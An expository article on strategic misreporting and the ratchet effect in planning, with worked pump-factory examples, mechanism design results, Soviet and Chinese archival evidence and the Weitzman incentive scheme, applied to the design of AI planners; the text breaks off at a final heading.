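# Strategic misreporting to AI planners and the ratchet effect

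## Why a planner depends on reports, and why people distort them

Strategic misreporting occurs when people deliberately distort what they tell an authority that sets their targets or hands out their resources. A factory manager who could make a hundred pumps says eighty and gets an easier target. A hospital department that needs ten nurses asks for fourteen because it expects a cut. The ratchet effect is a related habit that develops over time, in which people hold back good work now because it would bring a harder target later. Economists first encountered both in Soviet-type planned economies, but they can also occur elsewhere. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, mention the efficient typist who soon has more work than anyone else in the office.

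The theory grew out of an argument about socialism. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) recounts that price theory could show that free markets allocate goods well under some conditions, but not that a command economy would do worse. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the comparison should focus on communication, because knowledge of what people want and can do is spread among all of them. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz asked why anyone would communicate honestly. The field that followed, mechanism design, studies rules for making decisions when the people who hold the information have their own interests.

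### A planner, two factories and some steel

A planner is an office or AI system that sets targets or allocates resources from reports and records. The people and organisations that report to it are participants. A participant is a producer when it reports what it can make and a user when it reports what it needs, and most are both.

Suppose a planner is responsible for two factories, A and B, that make pumps. Each pump takes one tonne of steel. Every year the planner gives each factory a target (the output it must deliver that year) and a share of the steel. To do this well, the planner needs to know each factory's capacity (the most it could deliver with full effort and the inputs it has). With enough steel, A could make 100 pumps and B could make 50. The managers know this, but the planner knows only that A's capacity is between 80 and 100, based on an old list of machinery.

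Last year factory A made 80 pumps. That may have been all it could make, or it may have been able to make 100 with more effort. The planner sees only the output, which depends on both the factory's capacity (hidden information) and how hard its people work (hidden effort). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper to that year's economics prize, describes the same problem for a government that buys from a monopoly. In the model of Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, the firm's cost is C = β − e, where β is the firm's inherent cost and e is the effort its manager puts into reducing it. The government observes only C. A cost of 70 could be an inherent cost of 90 with 20 saved through effort, or an inherent cost of 75 with 5 saved. If the planner knew either capacity or effort, it could work out the other, so a manager who wants to avoid working harder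 also has to hide the factory's capacity.

### What each distortion earns

Under one simple rule, the planner asks the factory to report its capacity and sets the target at nine-tenths of that figure. It pays the factory $100 for every pump above the target and deducts $100 for every pump below. This example assumes, for now, that there is plenty of steel.

If A's manager honestly reports 100, the target is 90, and a year at full capacity earns $1,000. If the manager reports 80, the lowest figure the planner would believe, the target is 72 and the same year's work earns $2,800. Understating capacity is therefore worth $1,800. The manager can also use the lower target to work less. With a target of 72, making 82 pumps earns $1,000, which an honest manager would have to make 100 pumps to earn. Those 82 pumps would also look like a good result, because the manager reported a capacity of only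 80.

The 20 pumps that A's manager left out of the report are a hidden reserve, meaning capacity or stock that a participant keeps out of its reports as insurance against later demands. Not all such reserves come from greed. Under a rule that charges for every missing pump, a manager with no reserve could make a loss if a single lathe broke.

If the factories need 150 tonnes of steel between them and the planner has only 120, it scales every request down in the same proportion.

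| Steel requested by A and B | Share of request granted | Steel received by A and B | Pumps made in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 (both honest) | 80% | 80 and 40 | 120 |
| 100 and 100 (B doubles) | 60% | 60 and 60 | 110 |
| 200 and 100 (both double) | 40% | 80 and 40 | 120 |

When only B's manager overstates, B gets all the steel it can use and 10 tonnes to hoard, while A goes short. A's manager learns from this and doubles A's request too, which returns the allocation to where it began. The inflated requests still do harm, because neither manager can return to honest requests without losing steel. A third factory that joined and asked for exactly what it needed would receive less than two-fifths of that amount from the same 120 tonnes.

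A's manager can support both the low capacity figure and the high steel request with one false figure about waste. A planner who compares the two might object that a factory that can make only 80 pumps should not need 100 tonnes of steel. The manager can reply that the machines are old and waste steel, so each pump takes 1.25 tonnes.

### The second year

After a few such years, the planner might well stop relying on reports. It keeps the $100 bonus and deduction but now sets each year's target at the previous year's output.

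If steel is plentiful again and A begins with a target of 72, running at full capacity produces 100 pumps and earns the manager a $2,800 bonus. The next year's target is then 100, so another year at full capacity earns nothing, and any breakdown costs the manager money. If the manager instead makes only 72 pumps in the first year and runs at full capacity in the second, the bonus over the two years is still $2,800, for 28 fewer pumps. Each extra pump in the first year earns $100 but reduces the next year's bonus by $100, so the extra work brings no net pay. Over a longer career, a manager who reveals A's capacity receives $2,800 once, then faces a target of 100 that falls only if output falls.

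The ratchet effect occurs when people hold back now because good performance or a candid report will bring a harder target later. Freixas and colleagues trace it to the planner revising its incentive scheme based on what performance has revealed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Market power and regulation* (2014) describes the same effect in regulated industries, where a low-cost company that works hard and makes a large profit can expect stricter terms in its next contract.

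The planner in the second scheme asks for no report, but it has the same problem because it relies on the output figure instead, which the manager can distort in the same way. If capable factories copy the output of weaker ones, the planner can't tell them apart, and economists call this pooling. The outcome is separating if the capable factories produce more and so reveal their capacity. Which outcome occurs depends partly on how patient the manager is and how much the factories differ in capacity, and formal models of the ratchet effect make this relationship precise.

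### What honest reports cost

A rule is incentive-compatible if no participant can gain by lying when the others report honestly. A rule can look fair and still fail this test. In Myerson's example, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $100 or $20 to a buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 can expect to gain $30 by saying so and $45 by claiming $80.

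Myerson then looks for plans that give both parties a reason to report honestly. Under the plan that produces the most trade while treating the two sides alike, the object changes hands with a probability of only five-sixths when one party reports being eager to trade and the other reluctant. Overall, one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both does not happen. Better drafting would not remove such losses. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Hurwicz proved that in a standard exchange economy no incentive-compatible rule can be fully efficient if it also leaves nobody worse off for taking part.

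In planning, much of the cost is information rent, the extra reward a capable producer must get to reveal its capacity. As long as the nine-tenths rule gives a factory that reports 80 a target of 72 and $100 for each pump beyond it, A's manager can get $2,800 by lying and will not report truthfully for less. The planner could make the lie less attractive by paying weak factories a smaller bonus, but those factories would then have less reason to try. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that in Laffont and Tirole's model, every firm except the least efficient type earns some rent. The government could remove the rents by reimbursing all costs in full, but firms would then have no reason to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole's solution is to let the producer choose from a menu of target-and-reward pairs (in their case, payment terms), so that its choice reveals its capacity.

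### The revelation principle and its two conditions

There are endless possible rules, including questionnaires, auctions and several rounds of haggling. The revelation principle, a result from the 1970s, makes the search among them manageable. Under this principle, if everyone plays their best strategy under some rule, even if that involves lying, there is another rule that leads to the same outcome and makes telling the truth a best strategy for everyone.

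To prove this, suppose that under the old rule a producer of capacity t does best by sending the message m(t), which may be a lie, and that the rule h turns this message into the outcome h(m(t)). Under the new rule, the planner asks for the capacity directly and gives whoever reports t the outcome h(m(t)). The planner thus applies whatever distortion the producer would have chosen. If a producer of capacity t could gain by reporting some other capacity s, it could already have gained under the old rule by sending m(s) instead of m(t). But m(t) was its best message, so it cannot gain by misreporting.

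In the pump factory example, every manager in A's position reports 80 under the nine-tenths rule and gets a target of 72. The honest equivalent asks for the true capacity and assigns 72 whatever the answer. Managers then gain nothing by lying, but A still keeps its $2,800, so honesty is not free. The principle shows that a designer who wants the best achievable outcome need only search among incentive-compatible rules. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) points out that the principle does not guarantee that truth-telling is the only equilibrium under the new rule.

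Novikov also describes a Soviet counterpart, the "fair play principle", which the Moscow control theorist V.N. Burkov formulated in 1969. Under this principle, the planner gives each participant the plan that would suit it best if its report were true, chosen from a set of plans that its own report cannot alter. The participant then has no reason to distort its report. The Soviet and Western schools worked on closely related planning problems for years without citing each other.

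The revelation principle rests on two conditions that real planners often fail to meet. One is commitment, the planner's ability to bind itself in advance to how it will use information. Suppose a planner has collected honest reports and now knows that A can make 100 pumps and has a target of 72. Unless something stops the planner from acting on this next January, A's manager would have done better to report 80. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, explain that the simple form of the principle fails here because a truthful report reveals exactly whom the planner is dealing with, and a participant may have reason to lie if the planner cannot promise not to react. They conclude that the design must also specify how much the planner learns. One way to limit this is to use a mediator. In *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration*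 (2026), a trustworthy mediator runs the auction and issues the public signals that follow it, which makes honest reporting workable again for a seller who cannot commit to her later conduct.

Planners rarely commit in advance, although Freixas and colleagues observe that a planner never loses by being able to, since it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. They suggest that commitment is rare because the promise may not be credible, a successor may not feel bound by it, and a plan that covers every future contingency for many enterprises takes a great deal of work to write.

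The other condition is that participants can put what they know into a report. A's manager knows which lathe fails in damp weather and which orders could wait a week, but the planner's form has room for only one number. *Mechanism Design with Limited Communication* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2008) studies producers who must act before a deadline and so cannot pass on everything they know, which rules out full-revelation schemes. *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2014) finds that when communication is limited in this way, centralising production decisions does strictly worse than leaving them to the producers, even if the centre has designed its incentives as well as it can.

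### AI planners, and the order of the work

An AI planner is an AI system that does the planner's job, whether inside a firm or for a state. It may set sales quotas, departmental budgets or work shifts, share out computing power, or assign places on a waiting list. A forecasting tool that a manager consults and often overrules is not an AI planner, but it becomes one in practice if the manager approves whatever it proposes.

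The arithmetic of the pump factories is the same whether the planner is a person or an AI system. The two conditions look different with an AI planner, however. An AI system can read long reports in ordinary language from thousands of participants, which eases the limit on what a report can hold. It may also update its estimates from every record it receives, and then targets ratchet upwards without anyone deciding to raise them. Participants can use AI too. According to Novikov, learning systems have been both participants in mechanisms and designers of them since 2023. People also dispute whether AI could make planning a whole economy feasible, but the incentive problem arises even for a system that schedules one warehouse.

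Someone designing or judging an AI planner can start with the historical record, especially of Soviet and Chinese planning, to see where people gain by misreporting. The simplest design problem is getting a truthful report of capacity within a single period. A related problem is rationing a scarce resource among users who can overstate their needs. The ratchet effect arises over several periods, so the designer has to work out when a capable producer will hide its capacity, and then how to commit the planner not to exploit what it learns. If producers wouldn't believe such a commitment, the planner may be able to infer capacity from peers, audits and sensors instead of asking. Those data also come from people, so a system that learns from them has to allow for people's interest in shaping them. Once the planner is running, someone must test whether its targets are making people hold back.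 That has to happen before anyone can judge what an AI planner could get people to reveal and what they would still hide.

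## Finding where misreporting pays: the record of Soviet and Chinese planning

A designer can predict a good deal of misreporting by writing down, for each number the planner requests, who supplies it, what that person gains by overstating or understating it, and who is harmed if it is wrong. The Soviet Union is the best case to practise on because its planners ran an economy for some sixty years on reports from people whose pay depended on those reports, and historians can now compare what managers told Moscow with what inspectors found.

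A Soviet factory manager wanted the planner to underestimate the factory's capacity and overestimate the materials it needed. Once the target was set, the manager wanted reported output to meet it but preferably not exceed it by much. Officials higher up had similar interests. According to *Allocation under Dictatorship*, Gregory and Harrison's (2005) survey of research in Stalin's archives, ministries often proposed modest targets to the central planners while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories.

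### The Soviet planning year

On paper, the year began when the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, set priorities for the economy. Gosplan, the state planning commission, turned these into targets for the ministries, and each ministry divided its target among its factories. The factories sent up proposals for their output and requests for materials, and every level bargained with the one above. Each factory ended up with a target, which had the force of law, and an allotment of supplies. It then reported its output as a percentage of the target, which determined the bonus.

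Soviet factory directors received a bonus only if they met their target in full. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of Soviet accounting fraud, reports that a director whose monthly output fell 1% short lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. Suppose factory A has a target of 100 pumps, and its director gets 300 rubles for reaching it and nothing for falling short. A director with 99 pumps on the last day of the month has a strong reason to produce one more or falsely report it.

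In practice the bargaining never stopped. Gregory and Harrison found that almost every plan in the working files of ministries and enterprises is labelled "draft" or "preliminary". Searches of the ministries' archives have found only one final annual plan, for light industry in 1939. A typical enterprise received a few output assignments halfway through the plan period, and almost any superior could change them. Officials often set cost and productivity targets afterwards, for the record. Managers therefore had to guard against changes to the plan as well as broken equipment and late supplies.

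### What the witnesses and the files can show

Until 1991 foreigners had no access to the internal records, apart from papers the Germans captured during the Second World War. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the American economist Joseph Berliner instead interviewed people who had worked in Soviet factories. They came from a large group of Soviet citizens stranded in Western Europe after the war. In *The Contribution of the Soviet Archives*, Berliner describes them as army deserters, forced labourers from German factories and collaborators who had retreated with the occupiers. They could explain why managers hoarded materials and how they got away with it. But the interviewees weren't a random sample, so their accounts can't establish how often anything happened. Harrison adds that émigré witnesses often knew of events only at second hand.

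Researchers also read the Soviet press, which printed complaints about bad managers as part of an official campaign of "self-criticism", though censors chose what appeared. They could check published figures against the secret plan for 1941, which German troops captured and Allied troops later found in Germany. Its statistics were nearly identical to those the planning chief had announced in public. This is good evidence that the government published the figures it used itself, but not that factories had told the government the truth.

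After the Soviet Union collapsed and its archives opened, Markevich and Gregory (2003) used them in *Industrial Planning* to reconstruct how the government, the ministries and the factories planned supplies in the 1930s. In *Creating Soviet Industry*, Gregory and Markevich (2017) examined how the ministries of heavy and light industry dealt with those above and below them. The files contain what officials wrote to each other at the time, with no foreign reader in mind. But officials who complained to their superiors about greedy factories also had interests to protect, and most of the figures in the files came from the producers. Berliner concluded that the archives largely confirmed what researchers already believed about factories and added far more about the people at the top.

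Harrison counted cases of plan fraud in two sets of files. The first covers trials held after a secret decree of July 1946 ordered the courts to pursue false reports of plan fulfilment. The courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and justice officials summarised 59 of them for Moscow. The second set comes from the party's investigators, whose central files hold 101 cases from 1943 to 1962, 88 of which the investigators considered proven. Where the files give a figure, the fraud averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases.

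Those averages rest on 10 trials and 29 investigations, all of frauds that someone noticed and thought worth reporting to Moscow. In several rounds of interviews, by contrast, the émigrés agreed that small falsifications were everywhere and that large ones were rare because they were dangerous. The two accounts can both be true, since small frauds were less likely to end up in a case file. *Soviet Plan Fraud* illustrates this with a calculation in which the authorities record a third of major frauds and only about one minor fraud in a thousand. The calculation takes its ratio of minor to major offences from surveys of misconduct among scientists, so it gives a rough order of magnitude at best. Harrison has put the coded cases online, so readers can try other assumptions.

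### Hidden reserves and planning from the achieved level

Soviet managers hid reserves of equipment, materials, land and even workers, because a planner who knew of a reserve would put it to use. These reserves were valuable insurance against shortages. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet text written soon after the economic reform of 1965, concedes that shortages of materials and machinery sometimes made it impossible to use existing capacity fully.

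Hidden reserves could also make a producer's results look better. In 1958 a cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on undeclared land, which raised its reported yield. If a farm harvests 300 tonnes from 120 hectares but declares only 100 hectares, its reported yield rises from 2.5 to 3 tonnes per hectare. An inspector could not detect this by weighing the cotton, because the harvest figure is true.

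Only five of Harrison's party cases involved hidden reserves. In each, the manager had also committed other offences, and an insider had exposed the corruption or favouritism. Harrison suggests that such cases are scarce because the reserves generally worked. Fraud files are therefore a bad guide to hidden reserves, which may have been the most common distortion, and the interviews are better evidence.

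Planners knew about the reserves and tried to extract them. They usually planned "from the achieved level", setting the next target at the last result plus some increment. This method needed very little information beyond last year's output, which they already had. Gosplan had about 900 specialists in the early 1930s, and its most comprehensive balances covered only thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery.

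Adding the same percentage to every target works badly because factories differ in how much capacity they are hiding. Suppose factory A can make 100 pumps and has been making 80, while factory B can make 50 and has been making 50. If the planner raises both targets by 5% a year, B can't meet even the first increase, to 52.5. A can meet four, reaching about 97, before the fifth exceeds its capacity. The factory that is hiding nothing therefore fails first. A new manager can also use the rule to work out how much capacity to hide. Anyone who expects five annual increases of 5% should start at about 78 pumps out of a possible 100.

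Planning from the achieved level also produced the ratchet effect, and Harrison found a trace of it in managers' false reports. In the 16 party cases that give the figure, the lowest false claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%, even though managers were paid generously for exceeding the plan. Managers who were inventing output could as easily have claimed 110%. Few did, which suggests that they were thinking about the following year's target, although a modest lie is also less likely to attract an inspector.

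### Why cutting requests made them larger

Planners cut padded requests for materials, and managers who expected a cut asked for more, which led planners to cut further. For example, a factory might need 100 tonnes of steel a year to meet its target. Its manager expects the same percentage cut as last year and requests enough to leave 100 tonnes after it. When the steel falls short, the factory makes up the rest from an old stockpile or by barter. The planner sees that the factory met its target with less steel than it requested, concludes that the request was padded, and cuts ten percentage points deeper the next year.

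| Year | Cut the manager expects | Tonnes requested | Cut the planner makes | Tonnes received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 2 | 10% | 111 | 20% | 89 |
| 3 | 20% | 125 | 30% | 88 |
| 4 | 30% | 143 | 40% | 86 |
| 5 | 40% | 167 | 50% | 83 |
| 6 | 50% | 200 | 60% | 80 |

The factory's manager made an honest first request, but by the sixth year asks for twice what the factory needs. The planner's records seem to justify every cut. The factory has also had to find about 85 tonnes elsewhere, so the manager has learned to keep a bigger stockpile.

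The archives contain a case close to the last line of the table. Gregory and Harrison quote an exchange in which the minister of heavy industry asked how factories had received half the supplies they requested and still met their production plans in full. An official replied that he had found plans fulfilled at 102% with only 40% of the supplies, and had assumed that stocks were left over from the year before. When he checked that year, he found 103%, again with 40% of the supplies. If 40% was all the factories used, they had asked for two and a half times their needs. But they may also have drawn on hoards or traded with each other without the planners' knowledge, which Soviet managers did constantly, so the ratio alone can't show how much they padded their requests.

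A planner can't simply infer true needs from padded requests, because managers pad by different amounts. Soviet supply officials admitted they had no way to check orders. One described giving 100 units to one branch and 90 to another, then reversing the amounts the next quarter to see what happened.

The spiral of inflated requests did have a limit. When Soviet plants began making motor vehicles in 1932, the planners could fill only 15% of orders. By the last quarter of 1934 they were filling half, and by early 1937 almost 90%. Gregory and Harrison argue that growth in production doesn't fully explain the change. Users had learned that each year's allocation would start from the last one, so there was little point in asking for far more. Their requests became moderate but still weren't truthful, and the first allocation, which had been close to random, became an entitlement.

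Events at the end of 1932, when this restraint was removed, support this reading. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, cancelled the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries and told buyers and sellers to arrange supply themselves. Buyers immediately tried to place vastly inflated orders. Suppliers had no instructions on how to ration and were legally liable if they refused an order. This was one episode in a year of extreme shortage, so it doesn't show that decentralised ordering always fails, but it does suggest that custom, rather than honesty, had been restraining requests.

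Written justifications didn't help either, at least for vehicles. Researchers coded the case made in each request to a special reserve of vehicles that the leadership controlled in 1932 and 1933. Support from a political patron predicted approval, but economic arguments, such as a note that the vehicle was vital to the plan, did not. Applicants therefore had little reason to describe their needs accurately.

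### Choosing products to suit the measure

A manager can distort a report without falsifying any entry by making whichever products count most toward the target. Soviet factories made too many different products for planners to set a target for each, so most targets were set in rubles of output at official prices. Suppose factory A can make two kinds of pump.

| | Hours of work each | Official price | Weight | Rubles from 400 hours | Kilograms from 400 hours |
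|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pump | 1 | 100 rubles | 10 kg | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Large pump | 4 | 300 rubles | 50 kg | 30,000 | 5,000 |

The manager makes only small pumps if the target is in rubles and only large ones if it is in kilograms, regardless of what users need. Gregory and Harrison recount that in 1934 the managers of an aircraft factory were reprimanded for poor-quality work and, days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan in rubles.

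Managers could also meet a ruble target by raising prices. If the target is 10,000 rubles, A can deliver 100 pumps at 100 rubles or 80 pumps at 125. The archives contain many cases of producers pushing prices up, although economists had long assumed that Soviet firms took official prices as given. New products were especially useful for this, because planners had no old price to compare them with and could not easily tell how much work they took. The huge metals administration of the ministry of heavy industry had only three people in its pricing department.

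Managers misreported unfinished goods for similar reasons. F.I. Kushnirsky, who led a modelling team at a Gosplan research institute before emigrating, explains the practice in *Soviet Planning* (1982). Before 1965 the main measure of output included work in progress, so a factory could meet its target by starting many products and finishing few. Managers understated the volume of unfinished goods when the plan was being drawn up and overstated it when they reported results. The 1965 reform switched the measure to sales revenue to give customers more say. Factories could no longer meet the target with unfinished goods, but they still had an incentive to favour expensive products.

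### Pripiski and the end-of-month rush

When none of this was enough, managers reported output that did not exist. Russians called such entries *pripiski*, or "add-ons". In the simplest version, managers counted the next month's output towards the current month's plan. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in the Urals city of Cheliabinsk reported its August plan complete, although it did not finish the work until 15 September. That left two weeks for September's tanks, and at the end of the month 44% of them were still outstanding. The provincial party secretary knew about the shortfall and told the director to make it up quietly by 5 October. The factory reported 100.3% of the plan complete on 2 October but did not finish until the 15th. To keep its accounts consistent, it then had to report no output for the first half of October.

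A careful reader of the daily figures could have spotted that gap, but it came out when the factory won third prize in a national contest and its workers, who knew how many tanks they had built, began to grumble.

This case also shows how false reports go together with storming, the rush to finish work at the end of a plan period. Late deliveries of materials can cause storming even in an honest factory, but it shifts problems to where the target does not measure them. In Cheliabinsk's housing programme for 1960, builders completed more than half the year's plan in December, as they had in the two previous years. In the last days of the year, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plastering, water supplies, drainage or heating, and in some cases roofs. Repairs to the housing added in 1958 had already cost 16 million rubles.

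Comparing a seller's report with the buyer's can expose a false delivery, so Soviet managers made the buyer a partner. In November 1960 farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine were short of potatoes. The state buying office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons, which they would supposedly store until spring, and paid them 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. In spring there were no potatoes, and the farms bought back the missing crop at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million rubles. Both sides could show that they had met their plans, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

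In other cases the goods were real, but the planner counted them twice. In December 1958, officials in one district north-west of Moscow sent farm agents to buy dairy products from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns, so that the farms could sell them to the state again. Checking whether the partners' records matched would not have exposed either scheme. A planner needed to look for signs the partners could not easily fake, such as farms running out of cash or empty shop shelves.

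A planner can correct for more of this misreporting if it is steady. The British economist Alec Nove argued in 1956 that managers probably cheat about as much in one year as in another. If so, the level of Soviet output was overstated but its growth rate was not. However, Harrison's party cases came in three waves, during the war, around 1952 and around 1960. Harrison thinks the waves reflect more fraud and not just busier investigators, because a crackdown should bring in smaller offences, whereas the average fraud in these files was larger in years with more cases. The party's investigators also admitted that they had neglected the warnings before the last wave. There are too few files to settle the size of the waves, but a planner that subtracts a fixed percentage for exaggeration risks correcting by the wrong amount.

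### Inspectors and their interests

Stalin tried to get honest figures by relying on people who were not responsible for production. Gosplan's job was to report truthfully, and it could keep his trust even when industry did badly. This approach was sound but limited, because Gosplan still depended on producers for its figures and could audit them only occasionally. Other watchdogs had their own interests. Gregory and Harrison point out that even the secret police could claim more resources by exaggerating dangers.

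Regional party leaders were worse placed to act as inspectors, because their careers depended on the same plan-fulfilment percentages as the managers' bonuses. Insiders could report a fraud, but they usually had to go on working beside the people they had accused, and retaliation was normal. The penalties were also hard to predict. During the crackdown of 1946 and 1947, most of the accused went to prison and four received death sentences. In ordinary times, four out of five of the party's proven cases ended in a reassignment or something milder, and Harrison found no link between the size of the fraud and the punishment. Managers who missed their targets were therefore better off misreporting, since an honest report meant a certain loss of bonus and a false one carried only a small chance of a reprimand. Later reformers tried to change these incentives, for instance with bonuses in the 1970s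 for managers who volunteered a higher target.

### When officials overstated the harvest

Soviet factories usually understated what they could do, but it would be a mistake to build a planner that assumes all misreporting runs in that direction. Nikita Khrushchev promised in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would match American meat consumption, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million within a few years. The party chief of Riazan province, Aleksei Larionov, made very large pledges, won Khrushchev's public praise, and then had to meet them. Farms slaughtered their breeding stock to raise deliveries, and overstated the total by counting the same meat more than once and recording future deliveries as already made. By October 1960 the province's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. The scandal broke in January 1961,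 and Larionov shot himself.

China had gone through the same thing on a far larger scale during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid industrialisation from 1958 to 1960. Local officials competed to prove their loyalty by announcing record harvests, and reporting a small one could end their careers. The government first put the 1958 grain harvest at about 375 million tonnes, but later lowered the figure to about 200 million.

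Officials who exaggerated harvests were praised, while the villagers who had to live on the remaining grain went hungry. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes, needs 60 to eat, and must hand over 30% of its reported harvest. An honest report leaves it 70 tonnes. If the local official reports 200, the state takes 60 and leaves 40, which is 20 less than the village needs. A factory manager who overstated capacity, by contrast, would have been responsible for meeting the harder target.

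Exaggeration was not the only cause of the famine that followed, in which tens of millions of people died. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, calculate that the countryside kept enough food to avoid a severe famine if people had shared it evenly. They also find that rural death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years. Their explanation is that the government set its grain procurement from expected harvests, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust to the actual harvest.

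For example, suppose two regions have the same population and each needs 90 tonnes of grain. The planner expects harvests of 200 and 130 tonnes and wants to leave each region 110, so it sets procurement at 90 and 20. Both harvests then come in a fifth lower than expected, at 160 and 104. After procurement, the more productive region has 70 tonnes and the other has 84, so they are short by 20 and 6 tonnes, although nobody has lied. A planner that can't trust local reports may be tempted to fix procurement in advance and ignore the reports. The Chinese case shows the harm this can do when a true report of a bad harvest cannot change the demand.

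### The same traces in an AI allocator

People who report to an AI allocator can gain from misreporting in the same ways Soviet managers did, and they will often leave similar traces. Each trace also has innocent explanations. Output can be just above target because the target was well chosen, and a team can finish on the last day because parts arrived late. An auditor can use these traces to decide where to look first, then investigate further with statistical tests.

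| Report to the allocator | Likely distortion | Motive | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much a depot can deliver | Too low | An easier quota now, and room for later increases | Deliveries just above quota year after year; unexplained spare capacity in an emergency |
| How much computing power a team needs | Too high | Protection against an expected cut | Teams finish their projects on a fraction of what they requested; reserved machines stand idle |
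| Land, staff or machines used | Too low | A better productivity figure | Output is genuine, but electricity, wages or maintenance are too high for the declared inputs |
| Total value of work done | Accurate total, made up of whatever scores best | More credit for the same effort | Value rises while the number of items falls; users can't get the less profitable kinds |
| Jobs completed by the deadline | Unfinished or invented jobs included | A bonus that depends on reaching 100% | Claims cluster at 100% to 101%; little output just after the deadline; repairs and returns rise |
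| Deliveries confirmed by the receiver | Both sides confirm goods that never moved, or that moved twice | Both have targets to meet | Records match, but cash, stocks or customers' experience do not |
| A manager's account of how a whole region is doing | Too high | Promotion for the manager, while others bear the cost | Reported success rises as complaints, debts or shortages grow |

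## Getting a truthful report of capacity within one planning period

Soviet managers understated capacity because a low target carried no penalty and made the bonus easier to earn. A planner can reverse this by paying managers for the target itself, so that a manager who argues for a lower target gives up money. The Soviet government introduced a rule of this kind in 1971. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the MIT economist Martin Weitzman worked out what a manager would report under it. He left aside the effect of this year's report on next year's target, which needs a separate analysis.

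### A bonus for naming a high target

The planner announces a provisional target, a bonus for meeting it, and three rates: a, b and c. The producer then names its own target. Its planned bonus rises by b for each unit it adds to the provisional target and falls by b for each unit it takes off. At the end of the period, the producer earns a for each unit delivered above the target it named and loses c for each unit it falls short.

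Apart from a fixed sum that doesn't affect the choice, a producer that names a target T and delivers y earns:

- b × T + a × (y − T) if it delivers at least T
- b × T − c × (T − y) if it delivers less

Suppose a is 0.2 points, b is 0.4 points and c is 0.7 points, and each point is worth $100 to the manager. Factory A can make 100 pumps, and its manager knows it.

| Target named | Points for the target | Points for the difference | Total |
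|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | +4 | 36 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 120 | 48 | −14 | 34 |

The manager does best by telling the truth. Leaving a pump out of the target earns the manager 0.2 (a) for it instead of 0.4 (b). Promising a pump the factory can't make earns 0.4 but loses 0.7 (c) when the pump isn't delivered. This works only if a < b < c. If a were larger than b, managers would hide capacity, and if c were smaller than b, they would promise pumps they couldn't make. Soviet planners understood this and published standards that set a at least 30% below b and c at least 30% above it.

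The Soviet coal industry used the opposite order. According to Kushnirsky, miners earned normal wages for meeting a basic target and double wages for meeting an extra one, and productivity rose. Double pay is a good way to raise output, but it gives anyone who can influence the basic target a reason to keep it low.

A planner could avoid the problem by paying a flat rate per pump and setting no target. Weitzman objects that other producers need to know in advance how many pumps to expect. A plant has little use for extra pumps if it has ordered no motors for them, and it may have to stop production if pumps are missing.

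### What the manager reports when output is uncertain

Few managers know exactly what they will be able to deliver. Suppose A's output could be anywhere between 80 and 120 pumps, with every level equally likely. Raising the target by one pump gains the manager b − a, or 0.2 points, if output turns out to reach it. It loses c − b, or 0.3 points, if output falls short. Writing p for the probability of a shortfall, the manager keeps raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

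(1 − p) × (b − a) = p × (c − b), which gives p = (b − a) / (c − a)

With these rates p is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%, so the manager names a target of 96.

The planner therefore gets a percentile of what the manager expects, and the rates determine which one. If b lies halfway between a and c, the manager reports the median. If the planner raises c to 1.2, the chance of a shortfall drops to 20% and A's target drops to 88, although nothing about the factory has changed. An AI planner that treated 96 as a safe promise would face a shortfall in four periods out of ten.

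The reward for accuracy is also small. A's manager can expect 37.6 points after naming 96, 37.5 after naming 100 and 36 after naming 80. Hiding 16 pumps lowers the expected bonus by about 4%, and even a mild fear of a harder target next year could outweigh that loss.

Hildebrandt (1976), in *The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models*, noticed that a shopkeeper deciding how much stock to order solves the same problem. The 0.3 points correspond to the cost of an unsold item and the 0.2 points to the cost of running out. Hildebrandt also let the producer choose how much to spend on inputs. A producer that bears half of its costs spends until the last dollar adds half a dollar to its expected bonus. The percentile formula still holds as long as spending raises output without changing how predictable it is.

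Weitzman advised basing the rate b on the value to the economy of a unit promised in advance, a on the value of an unexpected extra unit, and c on the damage from an unexpected shortage. For raw materials, c should be high, because a shortage affects everyone who uses them. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had done this analysis.

Managers can also work harder when output looks likely to fall short. Suppose overtime can always produce another pump, and the extra work is as bad for A's manager as losing 0.5 points. That is less than the 0.7-point deduction, so the manager uses overtime to make up any shortfall, and 0.5 replaces c in the formula. The manager now names about 107 pumps and needs overtime in two periods out of three. The planner gets a higher target that it can rely on.

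### A menu that the report cannot change

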